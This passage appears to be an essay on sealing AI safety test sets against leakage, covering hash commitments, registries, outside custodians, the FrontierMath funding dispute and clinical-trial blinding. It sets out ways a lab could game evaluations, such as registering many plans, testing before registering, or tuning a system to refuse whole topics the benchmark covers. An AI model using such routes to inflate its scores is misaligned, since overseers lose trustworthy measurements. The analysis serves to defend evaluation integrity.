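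The checksum is MD5, an old hash function. Researchers showed in 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an author who prepares both files in advance could later swap one for the other without changing the checksum. The validation check makes a swap harder, and it seems very unlikely that anyone would attempt one for an advertising model, but a safety lab should use SHA-256.

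Avazu, one of their five datasets, raises a more serious issue. The published validation and test portions came from different days and had different click rates, so Wang and Du pooled them and split them again at random. They disclose that they had already used a third of the new test rows to select models. They retrained every model and searched their own model's settings again using only the new validation data, and found nothing clearly better than the settings they already had. With eight million test rows, chance has little effect on the results, so this seems a reasonable fix, though the test set was not strictly sealed.

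The new split also changed the ranking. On the original test portion, their main model scored 0.7661, slightly below the 0.7664 of an older model, FinalNet. On the new one, it led by 0.7617 to 0.7607. Their reason for the change is good, and they publish both results, but a sceptic would want a dated record showing that they chose the new split before seeing results on the old one. A list of models for the new test can't show this, even if the software enforces the list carefully.

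Neither of these protocols does much about runs that nobody reports. The Discovery Certification Protocol does more. It comes from Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, and it audits results that AI research agents produce. One of its questions is whether a fresh agent with the same starting information, but without the original agent's experiments, could reach the same result. In two audits on real data, none of 96 fresh attempts did. With 99% confidence, this puts the chance of success on a new attempt below

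1 − 0.01^(1/96) ≈ 4.7%.

A single success would have overturned the finding, so an auditor could reverse the verdict by quietly dropping one run. Under the protocol, every attempt therefore enters the ledger when it starts and stays there, even if it times out or crashes. Each audit also uses part of an error budget that the researchers set beforehand. If a lab allows a 5% chance of a false success across twenty equally important planned audits, each one has to pass at the 0.25% level, and abandoning an audit halfway doesn't return its share.

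Ning and colleagues assume the person making the claim might cheat. In a formal audit, an independent authority would hold the sealed test and anchor the records before the run. They ran their reported audits themselves, without such an authority, and issued no formal certificates. Their verification program lets anyone recompute the verdicts from the saved records, but it can't recover an attempt that was never recorded.

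PRML, a format for registering test criteria, is designed to do much less. Its developer describes it on the funding site Manifund. The user enters nine fields, including the metric, the dataset and the pass threshold, in a file with a standard layout. The user then hashes the file with SHA-256, gets an RFC 3161 timestamp and can add the hash to Rekor, a public log for software signatures. A checking program later returns "pass", "fail" or "tampered". The developer acknowledges that this proves only that the user set the criteria beforehand, and that PRML still lacks a standard way to link the file to evidence from the run.

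Hardly anyone uses such formats yet. According to the same page, a Singapore programme asks companies to publish their pass thresholds, but a reader can work out the decision rule in only 3 of its 29 published case studies. The developer also reports the best objection so far, from an assurance firm that already sets the criteria in its assessment plans before testing. A hash adds little for a client who trusts the firm, but it adds more for readers who have no relationship with the tester, as is usual for readers of safety reports.

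The page gave a public deadline for PRML to find users. The developer later moved it from December 2026 to February 2027 and widened the definition of success. The developer announced both changes, on the grounds that a project about fixing criteria in advance shouldn't change its own silently.

One proposal would hide the answers from the developers as well. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) describes a common interface for testing AI agents. Its reports are currently unsigned, so anyone who handles one can edit it. Wattamwar and colleagues plan to add hashes and signatures. They also plan a sealed mode that stores the expected answers as commitments, which the testing software can check but the developers can't read.

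If the software can check an answer against a commitment, a team running it on its own machines can try guesses until one matches. A nonce doesn't help if the software needs access to it, so someone else would have to hold the nonces or limit the number of checks. A correct answer in different words also produces a different hash, so the method suits numbers and short labels better than judgements about deception. The questions remain readable, and in a safety test they are most of what needs to stay secret.

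### Where records run out

The lab's records could pass every check even if the training team had read all 200 prompts, because reading a file doesn't change its hash. The people who wrote the prompts knew them before the file was hashed, and if one of them joined the training team in April, the move would not create a log entry.

The log has a similar gap, because it covers only the encrypted copy. The prompts may also exist in a contractor's drafts, a nightly backup or a chat between colleagues. Wang and Du acknowledge a small version of this problem in their own software, which guarantees a single test run only within one output folder and can't detect a run that writes its results elsewhere.

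A lab could also cheat more deliberately by making several commitments and opening only one. It could register twenty plans in March, each hidden behind its own hash and naming a different version of the method. In May it tests all twenty, opens the plan for the version that scored 6% and never mentions the others. The reader sees a real timestamp and a plan that the lab followed exactly, but the result is as inflated as if there had been no plan. A timestamping authority does not prevent this, since it will sign any number of hashes without telling anyone.

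The standard reply is a public registry that lists every commitment under the developer's name, so that readers can count them. This works only if readers ignore any plan that isn't in the registry, and if a plan still unopened after some deadline counts as a failure. The registry also has to verify the identity of whoever registers a plan, or the developer can register the other nineteen plans under contractors' names.

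A registry still can't stop a lab from running the test first. A lab could test its model privately in February, like the result, register a plan on 2 March and do the "only" run in May, and every date on record would be genuine. This seems the most serious weakness of the approach, because the lab doesn't have to forge anything and perhaps only one or two people need to know. The best technical defence is a test that didn't exist before the freeze, such as simulated cases generated from seeds that a randomness beacon publishes afterwards. This is hard to do with prompts that people write by hand.

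In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished mathematics research, as a challenge to AI systems. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later, on 13 February. Encryption keeps a file secret, but it doesn't always hold its author to one text. With some common ciphers, a careful cheat can prepare an encrypted file that opens to different texts under two different keys, so it is safer to publish a hash of the answers too. This weakness would matter more for a safety test, where the answer key defines what counts as a failure, than it does for mathematics, where readers can check a proof no matter when it was written.

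The project's material also existed outside the encrypted file. The mathematicians had tried out about twenty candidate questions on Google and OpenAI models. They turned off the option to share data for training, but by their reading of the terms, Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, with longer periods in some cases. There is no sign that either company misused the chats, but outsiders couldn't have checked, even with the encrypted file. Participants also ran the AI systems themselves, so nobody could verify how much human help the systems had received.

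The organisers changed both things for the next round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes early trials only on services that promised to retain no data. This excluded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organisers tested later. They then ran all four competing systems themselves, each on a fresh cloud machine, and committed to publishing the code and logs. Because the organisers held the problems, the argument no longer depended on the competitors' own records.

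## The case for an outside custodian

A lab that gains from a good score has a reason to read the test early, run it twice or leave out a bad result. An outside custodian is meant to prevent this by holding the test set and controlling its use. The custodian writes the test or receives it from whoever wrote it, runs it on the lab's model and reports the result. Clinical trials follow similar logic when a central office, rather than the treating doctor, assigns patients to treatments.

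Even honest people who have spent a year on a method will tend to favour it when they decide whether a crashed run counts or whether a half-truth is a lie. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical when companies check their own work, given how that has gone in other industries.

A custodian also addresses the most serious weakness of a developer's own records. A lab that owns its 200 prompts can test a model privately in February and register a plan in March, but it can't do this with prompts it has never had. Since every score has to come from the custodian, the custodian also knows how many versions the lab tested. Developers accept at least part of this case. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises outside evaluators to use private or newly written tasks where they can.

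### Running a test on someone else's model

Suppose a nonprofit writes the 200 prompts and the scoring rule and keeps both. When the lab finishes its model, it gives the nonprofit access to that version and asks it to run the test. The nonprofit sends the prompts, grades the answers and publishes the failure rate. How much this proves depends on details that are rarely published with the score.

A custodian is not the only party who holds the test items, since the people who wrote them know them too. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark whose organisers bought prompts from three suppliers under contracts that forbid the suppliers from licensing the same data to anyone else.

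The custodian also has to decide which models to test and how often. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, chooses the models for its verified leaderboard itself. It runs each test once, spends at most $10,000 on a run, and tells companies not to use its evaluations to improve their models. Without limits of this kind, a developer could learn about the test from the scores alone.

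The results a developer gets back also matter. AILuminate grades each system from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each of twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime or self-harm. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that developers use the detailed grades to identify what needs work. That is reasonable, but a developer who uses the grades this way has consulted the test.

Deciding how much to tell the lab about its model's failures is probably the hardest part. If the model deceives people on 12 of the 200 prompts, the lab's engineers will want to read those 12 conversations. The nonprofit could hand them over and replace the 12 prompts from a reserve. But the lab's model already passes the remaining 188, so the nonprofit should replace all 200. A stricter custodian reports only totals. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives results for individual environments (the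 small games that make up its newest test) only when those environments are already public.

### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over custody of a test set concerns FrontierMath, a collection of original and very hard math problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced it in November 2024. Epoch had the mathematicians who wrote the problems sign nondisclosure agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email. According to news coverage, the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

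On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not explain at the time what OpenAI had received in return.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained the arrangement in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known about the funding. It confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

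The contract also barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch requested permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. However, Epoch acknowledged that the contract never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and it had told some of them, but not systematically.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, replying to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the FrontierMath problems, though only verbally. Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further on Twitter, saying the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This is plausible, partly because OpenAI can't have had most of the problems for long, but outsiders had no way to check it.

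The difference between the two statements matters because a company can keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use them to choose among experimental models. One commenter pointed out that testing a final model measures a lab's progress, while testing many small models and snapshots helps the lab make further progress. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* raised the subtler possibility that OpenAI might use the solutions to validate a second model that grades reasoning step by step, and that such a grader could help a lot with later training.

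Several people urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted this would be very reassuring, because nobody could easily check compliance and people often train on data without noticing. Another commenter replied that a written promise would at least carry more legal risk if a whistleblower exposed a breach. Both points seem right.

The holdout was weaker than it first sounded. Besiroglu described it as unseen by OpenAI, but at about the same time Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the team was still developing it. Epoch AI then published terms under which OpenAI would receive the text of the 50 problems and only the solutions would stay secret. Withholding the solutions is decent protection in mathematics, where the solution is the hard part, but it would be almost worthless for a safety test, because anyone who reads the lab's 200 prompts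 can see what an honest answer would look like.

Epoch later ran the released o3 and got a lower score than the one OpenAI had announced. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* explains that this didn't mean OpenAI had lied, because its December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better software around the model, or a different selection of problems (an earlier version of the set had 180, and Epoch's had 290). ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before release, added that the public version was a different model. The gap is therefore poor evidence of cheating, but it does suggest that a score means little until someone establishes which system produced it.

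Epoch's later arrangements are better. Of the 50 even harder problems in Tier 4, two were public, OpenAI had 28 with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 non-public problems at least once in two runs, and that five of the eight were among Epoch's 20. The model therefore solved 25% of Epoch's problems and 11% of OpenAI's. If the two groups were equally hard, a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about 18% of the time, so it shows very little about the model, but it isn't the pattern one would expect if OpenAI had trained on its share.

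In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and still has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch sells access to the programs that check answers for a newer collection of unsolved problems, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, and commits to offering that access uniformly and giving nobody exclusive rights.

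### Public, practice and private sets

Custodians usually publish some items so that developers can see what kind of test they face, and keep the rest hidden. This was the status of three of the best-documented tests in 2026.

| Test | Items developers can study | Hidden items | Access to the hidden items |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (v2) | 12 problems | 326 problems | Epoch runs the tests; OpenAI has a subset |
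| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 environments | 55 semi-private and 55 private | Semi-private items go to commercial models through their providers; competition entries face the private ones offline |
| AILuminate safety test | 12,000 practice prompts per language | 12,000 official prompts per language, plus a reserve | Developers apply for an official test |

AILuminate's practice and official sets are random draws from one pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. A system that does much better on the practice set than on the official set has probably adapted to the practice set. According to the 2025 description, a tenth of the practice set was public and the rest was available on request. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, now calls all 12,000 practice prompts public.

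Ghosh and colleagues let suppliers write some prompts as variants of a common seed, so these prompts are related, like prompts built from a shared template. Unless someone kept each family of related prompts together, drawing both sets at random from one pool will have put relatives of the official prompts into the practice set. Training on the practice set could then improve the official grade too, and comparing the two sets wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

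The organisers can also rotate reserve prompts into the official set and watch for signs of overfitting, and they can permanently ban a system from the benchmark if, for example, its developer tunes it to refuse whole topics because the test covers them. They keep the details of their automated grader secret because a developer who knew them could build the grader into its product as a filter and get a perfect score from a system that wasn't perfectly safe.

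Scale AI runs private leaderboards for language models on the same general principle of hiding the test from developers. It also sells training data to developers, so a reader would want to know how it keeps the two businesses separate.

Governments also hold tests, often on risks where they have security expertise. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, so it needs developers' money much less than a small nonprofit does. It still needs their cooperation, because developers take part voluntarily. The institute publishes more than most of its counterparts, but government reporting is generally sparse. Outsiders usually can't find out how many items a government test contains or who can open them.

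### Sending the test to the company it judges

A custodian can download an open-weight model and test it on its own machines. A closed model runs on servers the developer owns or rents, so the custodian has to send every prompt there in a form the server can read. After one run, those servers have handled all 200 prompts and all the deceptive answers. If the prompts arrived from the nonprofit's account in a single afternoon, an employee with access to the logs could probably find them easily.

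Giving a lab the prompts invalidates the test result for its next model, because the lab will have had them throughout that model's development. The first result still holds as long as the model was already finished and the lab didn't swap in another one for the test.

Epoch AI ran into this problem with Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro was not yet available through an API, so Epoch entered the problems, including the 20 it was holding out, into OpenAI's web app. OpenAI still didn't have the solutions. Epoch also let the models search the web because it considers looking up mathematics papers legitimate. ARC Prize keeps web search off in its tests because a search could leak hidden tasks.

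The usual safeguard is a no-logging agreement, often called zero data retention, in which the provider promises not to store prompts after processing them. ARC Prize requires one from every provider it tests. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has given outside evaluators zero data retention "where needed".

These agreements are worth having because a company that breaks one risks a lawsuit, a scandal and the loss of a test it finds useful, and any employee who knows about the breach could report it. One participant in the FrontierMath discussion thought such pressures made it unlikely that OpenAI would search its logs for test questions, with odds of perhaps two to one or better against it, but had become less confident over time. Odds of two to one would still leave a one-in-three chance of a search, which is not very reassuring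 if a safety claim depends on there having been none.

Critics object mainly that the custodian can't verify the developer's promise, because a deleted log and a secretly copied one look the same from outside. The wording matters too, since a promise not to train on the prompts permits a developer to test other models on them, and a promise not to store them may not cover automated systems that inspect traffic as it arrives. Ghosh and colleagues include prompts reaching model vendors in their own risk register. One of the remedies they list counts only if the custodian has confirmed with all of the developer's engineering staff that nobody will record the prompts, which seems infeasible at a large AI company.

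ARC Prize calls its hidden tasks "semi-private", acknowledging that they may leak a little over time, and releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can tune their models on the public tasks, so if semi-private scores start to catch up with public ones, the hidden tasks may have leaked.

Scores on the two sets can converge because of a leak or because models have become good at both. On ARC-AGI-3 the public environments are harder, so a leak would widen the gap instead of closing it. A custodian who relied on comparing scores would have to work out in advance how a leak would change the gap on each version of the benchmark.

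The fully private set never reaches a model provider. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* requires entrants to submit their programs through Kaggle, which runs them without internet access. Developers of closed models usually won't hand over their weights on those terms, so the best-protected items can't be used to test the models that matter most for safety. Some other benchmarks generate new questions for every run, but the templates must then stay secret. Another approach hides the test and the model from each other inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory its operator can't read. Brundage and colleagues mention trials of this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small, non-production systems.

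### The custodian's own interests

Custodians also have conflicts of interest, most obviously over money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. But an assessor may still worry that getting the next contract depends on it. Brundage and colleagues add that assessors rely on developers for early access to future models, which gives even unpaid assessors a reason to soften bad news.

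Control over publication may matter more than payment. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require assessors to submit research for approval before publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and testers such as METR and Apollo Research have published reports after going through it. Still, an assessor who measured a 15% failure rate on one snapshot and 6% on the next might need the company's permission to mention the 15%, so the public might not learn about every run the custodian knew of.

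ARC Prize has stricter rules. It accepts donations and computing credits from AI companies, discloses them, and gives sponsors no access to hidden tasks and no power to delay results. It publishes a result within 30 days of finishing the test or, for an unreleased model, within 30 days of the model's release. A model that is never released therefore has no deadline. A company could have ARC Prize test three unreleased candidates and release only the best one without breaking this rule, although ARC Prize's refusal to act as a development tool makes this unlikely.

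Staff movement is hard to control in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluation of the most advanced models at specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes. They recommend public registers of financial interests, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares directly in a company they audit. Where a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do narrow technical work on an audit led by someone else. At ARC Prize, staff and board members who hold shares in a lab, or have a past or pending job there, recuse themselves from decisions about testing it.

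Auditors in other fields often have to keep any single client below 10% or 15% of their fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt AI auditors can do this, since so few companies build frontier models, and they suggest the limit may have to be higher. A higher limit is realistic, but it would leave an auditor more dependent on each client than an accounting firm is allowed to be.

### Auditing the custodians

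In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, or AVERI (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that is trying to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. AVERI published *Frontier AI Auditing* at launch.

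Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States created to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. It could set standards, inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

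Who should pay is unsettled. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy as possibilities, but find too little evidence to recommend one. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Insurers would then have good reason to want an honest test, but only for harms that lead to claims, and a model might quietly mislead its users for years without causing one.

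AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, and its donors included the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

A useful audit of a sealed test's custodian could be fairly modest. An auditor could compare the custodian's access log with its published results, ask about any missing runs, and read its contracts with funders, suppliers and model providers. An auditor who read Epoch's contract with OpenAI in November 2024 would have learned then what many of the mathematicians learned two months later.

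## How clinical trials and physics experiments keep and check a seal

Researchers in clinical trials and physics experiments have worked for decades with information hidden from them. Clinical trials have also produced a large body of evidence on how often a seal fails and how much the failure distorts the result.

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a new drug or an alternative such as a placebo. Three safeguards, which people often confuse, keep the comparison fair. *Allocation concealment* means that whoever recruits patients can't foresee which treatment the next patient will get. *Blinding* means that patients, clinicians or the people who assess outcomes don't know after assignment who got which treatment. *Locking* means that the team fixes the data and the analysis plan before it learns who got which treatment.

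### Hiding the next assignment

A doctor who believes in the new drug and knows that the next patient to join will get the placebo may describe the trial less warmly to a promising candidate, or hold that person back for a later slot. If this happens often enough, the healthier patients end up on the drug, which then looks better than it is. *Blinding* can't prevent this, because the bias enters before treatment starts. Conversely, a surgical trial can conceal its upcoming assignments perfectly even though every surgeon will later know which operation took place.

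The British streptomycin trial of 1948 kept its assignments in sealed envelopes marked only with the hospital's name and a number. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* reports that most people regard it as the first properly conducted randomised trial. Trials still use envelopes, with refinements. Schulz (1995), in *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials*, recommends opaque, numbered envelopes that staff open strictly in order, after writing the patient's name on the outside. Carbon paper inside copies the name onto the assignment, recording that the recruiter committed to the patient before seeing the treatment.

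Central randomisation keeps the list out of the hospital. The recruiter gives the patient's details to a trial office, by phone or through its computer system. The office checks that the patient is eligible, records the enrolment and only then reveals the assigned treatment.

Recruiters can sometimes work out the next assignment without seeing the assignment list. Many trials balance their groups in blocks, for example two drug patients and two placebo patients in every four. If the trial isn't blinded and the first three patients in a block got drug, placebo and drug, the fourth must get the placebo. Schulz recommends varying the block size at random to prevent this.

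Schulz and a colleague ran more than 20 workshops for young doctors and asked, with a promise of anonymity, whether they had ever deciphered an assignment in advance or watched someone do it. At every workshop, more than half described at least one case. Most cases involved careless arrangements, such as a list that staff could read. A few people had made a real effort, including one physician who searched the lead investigator's office. Many of the people responsible just didn't understand why the secrecy mattered. These answers don't mean that half of all trials were compromised, since many of the doctors had worked on several.

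Outsiders made mistakes too. One pharmacy charged a trial $150 per patient to handle the randomisation, then ran out of one of the two drugs over a weekend. Its pharmacists gave everyone the other drug "to avoid slowing enrollment". They probably had no stake in the result, so being disinterested may not be enough to make an outside custodian reliable for an AI test. Schulz's most important rule is that whoever prepares the list should not recruit patients, treat them or assess their outcomes.

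### Blinding, code breaks and the final lock

Once a patient has joined a blinded trial, the assignment has to stay hidden for months or years. In a drug trial, someone outside the clinical team usually packs the drug and the placebo in identical numbered containers and keeps the list that links numbers to treatments. "Double-blind" doesn't specify who is kept unaware of the assignments, so under the standard protocol checklist, which *Addressing financial and health-related social needs among patients with cancer* reproduces, trialists should name each blinded group. They should also state when and how staff may reveal a patient's treatment.

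A doctor treating a trial patient who has collapsed may need to know what was in the capsules. An emergency code break reveals that patient's treatment without revealing anyone else's. Some trials give each hospital a sealed envelope per patient. Others use a central system, available at any hour, that records who asked, when and why, much like an access log for a test file. The doctor is supposed to tell only those who need the information to treat the patient.

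Somebody also has to watch for signs that the treatment is harming people, and in many large trials an independent data monitoring committee does this. A statistician outside the trial team prepares results split by treatment, the committee discusses them in private, and the team normally receives only a recommendation to continue, change or stop the trial.

Even these private looks raise the chance of a false positive. If the committee stopped the trial at the first result to pass the usual 5% threshold, five evenly spaced looks would give a useless treatment about a 14% chance of appearing to work. Trials therefore set stricter thresholds for early looks. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, still judge that trials stopped early for benefit probably overestimate that benefit.

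At the end of a trial, data staff resolve missing and contradictory entries while still blinded, then lock the database by removing permission to edit it. By this point the statisticians should have signed a plan that sets out which outcome counts most, whom to include and how to treat dropouts. The holder of the treatment codes releases them only after these steps. If the codes were released earlier, a team could decide whether to exclude an awkward patient after seeing which side the exclusion would help. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, includes the registration date and where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan among the items authors should report.

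### How much a broken seal distorts the result

*Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (1983) looked for direct signs of steering in 145 papers on treatments for heart attacks. It counted papers in which at least one characteristic that affects a patient's prospects was unevenly spread between the groups. This was true of 14% of papers where randomisation was concealed, 27% where it may not have been concealed, and 58% where there was no randomisation. The concealed trials may have had no steering at all, because a paper that compared three unrelated characteristics at the 5% level would find at least one imbalance by chance about 14% of the time.

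In *Empirical evidence of bias*, Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues (1995) measured how inadequate concealment affected results in 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of trials of the same treatment) in pregnancy and childbirth. They compared odds ratios, the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by 41% on average compared with well-concealed trials, and trials that didn't describe their concealment clearly did so by 30%. A 41% exaggeration would make a treatment that really cuts the odds of a bad outcome by 20% appear to cut them by 53%. Trials that weren't double-blind exaggerated the odds ratio by 17%.

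Later estimates of concealment's effect are much smaller, roughly 8 to 10%. The early figure came from one branch of medicine, and it may have included the effects of other kinds of carelessness that tend to accompany poor concealment.

The evidence on blinding is more confusing. The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), covered 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials. Each meta-analysis included both blinded and unblinded trials, and the researchers analysed the blinding of patients, clinicians and assessors separately. To their surprise, they found no clear average effect for any of the three. In contrast, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled 47 studies of the question and found modest exaggeration of treatment effects, and Wang and colleagues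 pooled 41 and found larger effects for some outcomes.

The table gives the odds ratio in trials without a safeguard divided by the odds ratio in trials with it. A figure below 1 means trials without the safeguard found a larger benefit. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Missing safeguard | Source | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | Schulz and colleagues | 0.59 |
| Allocation concealment | Wang and colleagues | 0.92 (0.88 to 0.97) |
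| Blinding of patients, outcomes they report themselves | Moustgaard and colleagues | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Blinding of patients, outcomes they report themselves | Wang and colleagues | 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48) |
| Blinding of assessors, subjective outcomes | Moustgaard and colleagues | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Blinding of assessors, subjective outcomes | Wang and colleagues | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| Blinding of assessors, yes-or-no outcomes | Pitre and colleagues | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |

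Part of the disagreement comes from imprecision. MetaBLIND's interval for patient-reported outcomes includes both a large exaggeration and a sizeable effect in the other direction, so its finding of "no clear effect" doesn't show that there is no effect.

MetaBLIND also made a different kind of comparison, between separate trials, and unblinded trials may differ from blinded ones in other ways. For example, they may more often be loosely run trials in ordinary clinics, where treatments tend to work less well, and this could hide any exaggeration of the effect due to the lack of blinding. Some trials counted as blinded will have lost their blinding along the way. Reviewers may also be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when their results agree.

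Comparisons within a single trial avoid most of these problems. Moustgaard and colleagues cite reviews of 51 trials that had both blinded and unblinded assessors, in which the unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes exaggerated odds ratios by 36% on average. But few trials are built this way, and those that are may not be typical. Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.36 seems to come from even fewer trials. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of 12 trials that randomised patients to blinded and unblinded parts, where missing blinding exaggerated effects by 0.56 standard deviations in complementary medicine. The usual conversion turns 0.56 into a ratio of 0.36, so the two figures probably describe the same few trials.

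Blinding probably matters a lot when someone with a preference makes a judgement call, and much less when a laboratory machine produces the number. Moustgaard and colleagues found no such pattern in their data, but they still advise trialists to keep blinding until someone replicates the study.

Blinding also seems to affect reports of harm. In *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, odds ratios for harm in trials without blinded participants were on average 0.68 times those in blinded trials, so treatments looked less harmful when participants knew what they were getting. Of these results, this is probably the closest to an AI safety test, where the developer hopes to see few failures.

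### Asking people to guess

*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* reports that most trials never check whether their blinding held. Those that do usually ask participants which treatment they think they received and summarise the answers in an index.

Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, checked blinding among 278 women who were trying to conceive. Half had the lining of the womb scratched, and the other half had a sham procedure.

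| | Guessed scratching | Guessed sham | Didn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had scratching | 89 | 18 | 32 | 139 |
| Had sham | 40 | 72 | 27 | 139 |

The Bang index treats each group separately. It is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones:

Scratching: (89 − 18) / 139 = 0.51

Sham: (72 − 40) / 139 = 0.23

A value of 0 means that right and wrong guesses balance, as they would if people guessed at random, and 1 means that everyone guessed right. As a rule of thumb, researchers accept values between about −0.2 and 0.2, or sometimes between −0.3 and 0.3.

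The James index gives one number for the whole trial and treats "don't know" as the best sign of blinding. With two groups it comes to:

J = ½ [1 + d − (1 − d)(1 − w/e)]

Here d is the share of people who answered "don't know" (59 of 278, or 0.21). Among those who guessed, w is the share who guessed wrong (58 of 219, or 0.26), and e is the share who would have guessed wrong if guesses were unrelated to treatment (0.50). This gives J = 0.42. J is 1 if everyone answers "don't know", 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, and 0 if everyone guesses right. Both indices suggest that many of the women could tell which treatment they had received. Scratching did hurt more, with an average pain score of 4.5 out of 10 against 1.4.

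A blinding index can mislead when it is read for one group alone. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) describes an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real. The Bang index for that group is 1, which suggests that blinding failed completely. But 19 of the 21 patients who had sham acupuncture also thought it was real, so beliefs hardly differed between the groups and could hardly have biased the comparison.

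Some methodologists reject these tests because a correct guess may come from the outcome rather than from a leak. For example, in a perfectly blinded trial, 80% of patients might improve on the drug and 40% on the placebo. If everyone who improves guesses "drug" and everyone else guesses "placebo", the Bang index is 0.6 in the drug group and 0.2 in the placebo group. The test would then wrongly indicate a broken seal because the drug worked.

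Lensen and colleagues saw this on a small scale. Scratching had no detectable effect on pregnancy, but among women who guessed at the end of the trial, 14 of the 17 who had become pregnant thought they had been scratched, compared with 44 of the 119 who had not become pregnant. Asking early avoids this problem, and the early guesses in this trial also pointed to broken blinding. However, an early test misses later leaks, and asking repeatedly may encourage participants to find out which group they are in. An unexpectedly good score on an AI test is similarly ambiguous, because it could reflect either a leak or a better method.

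### The hidden clock at Fermilab

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron. When it circles in a magnetic field, its spin wobbles at a rate that depends slightly on every kind of particle in nature, including any that physicists haven't discovered. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had measured a rate about 2.4 parts per million away from the theoretical prediction. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, was designed to check that measurement. Everyone on the team knew both the earlier measurement and the prediction, so they knew which results would be exciting.

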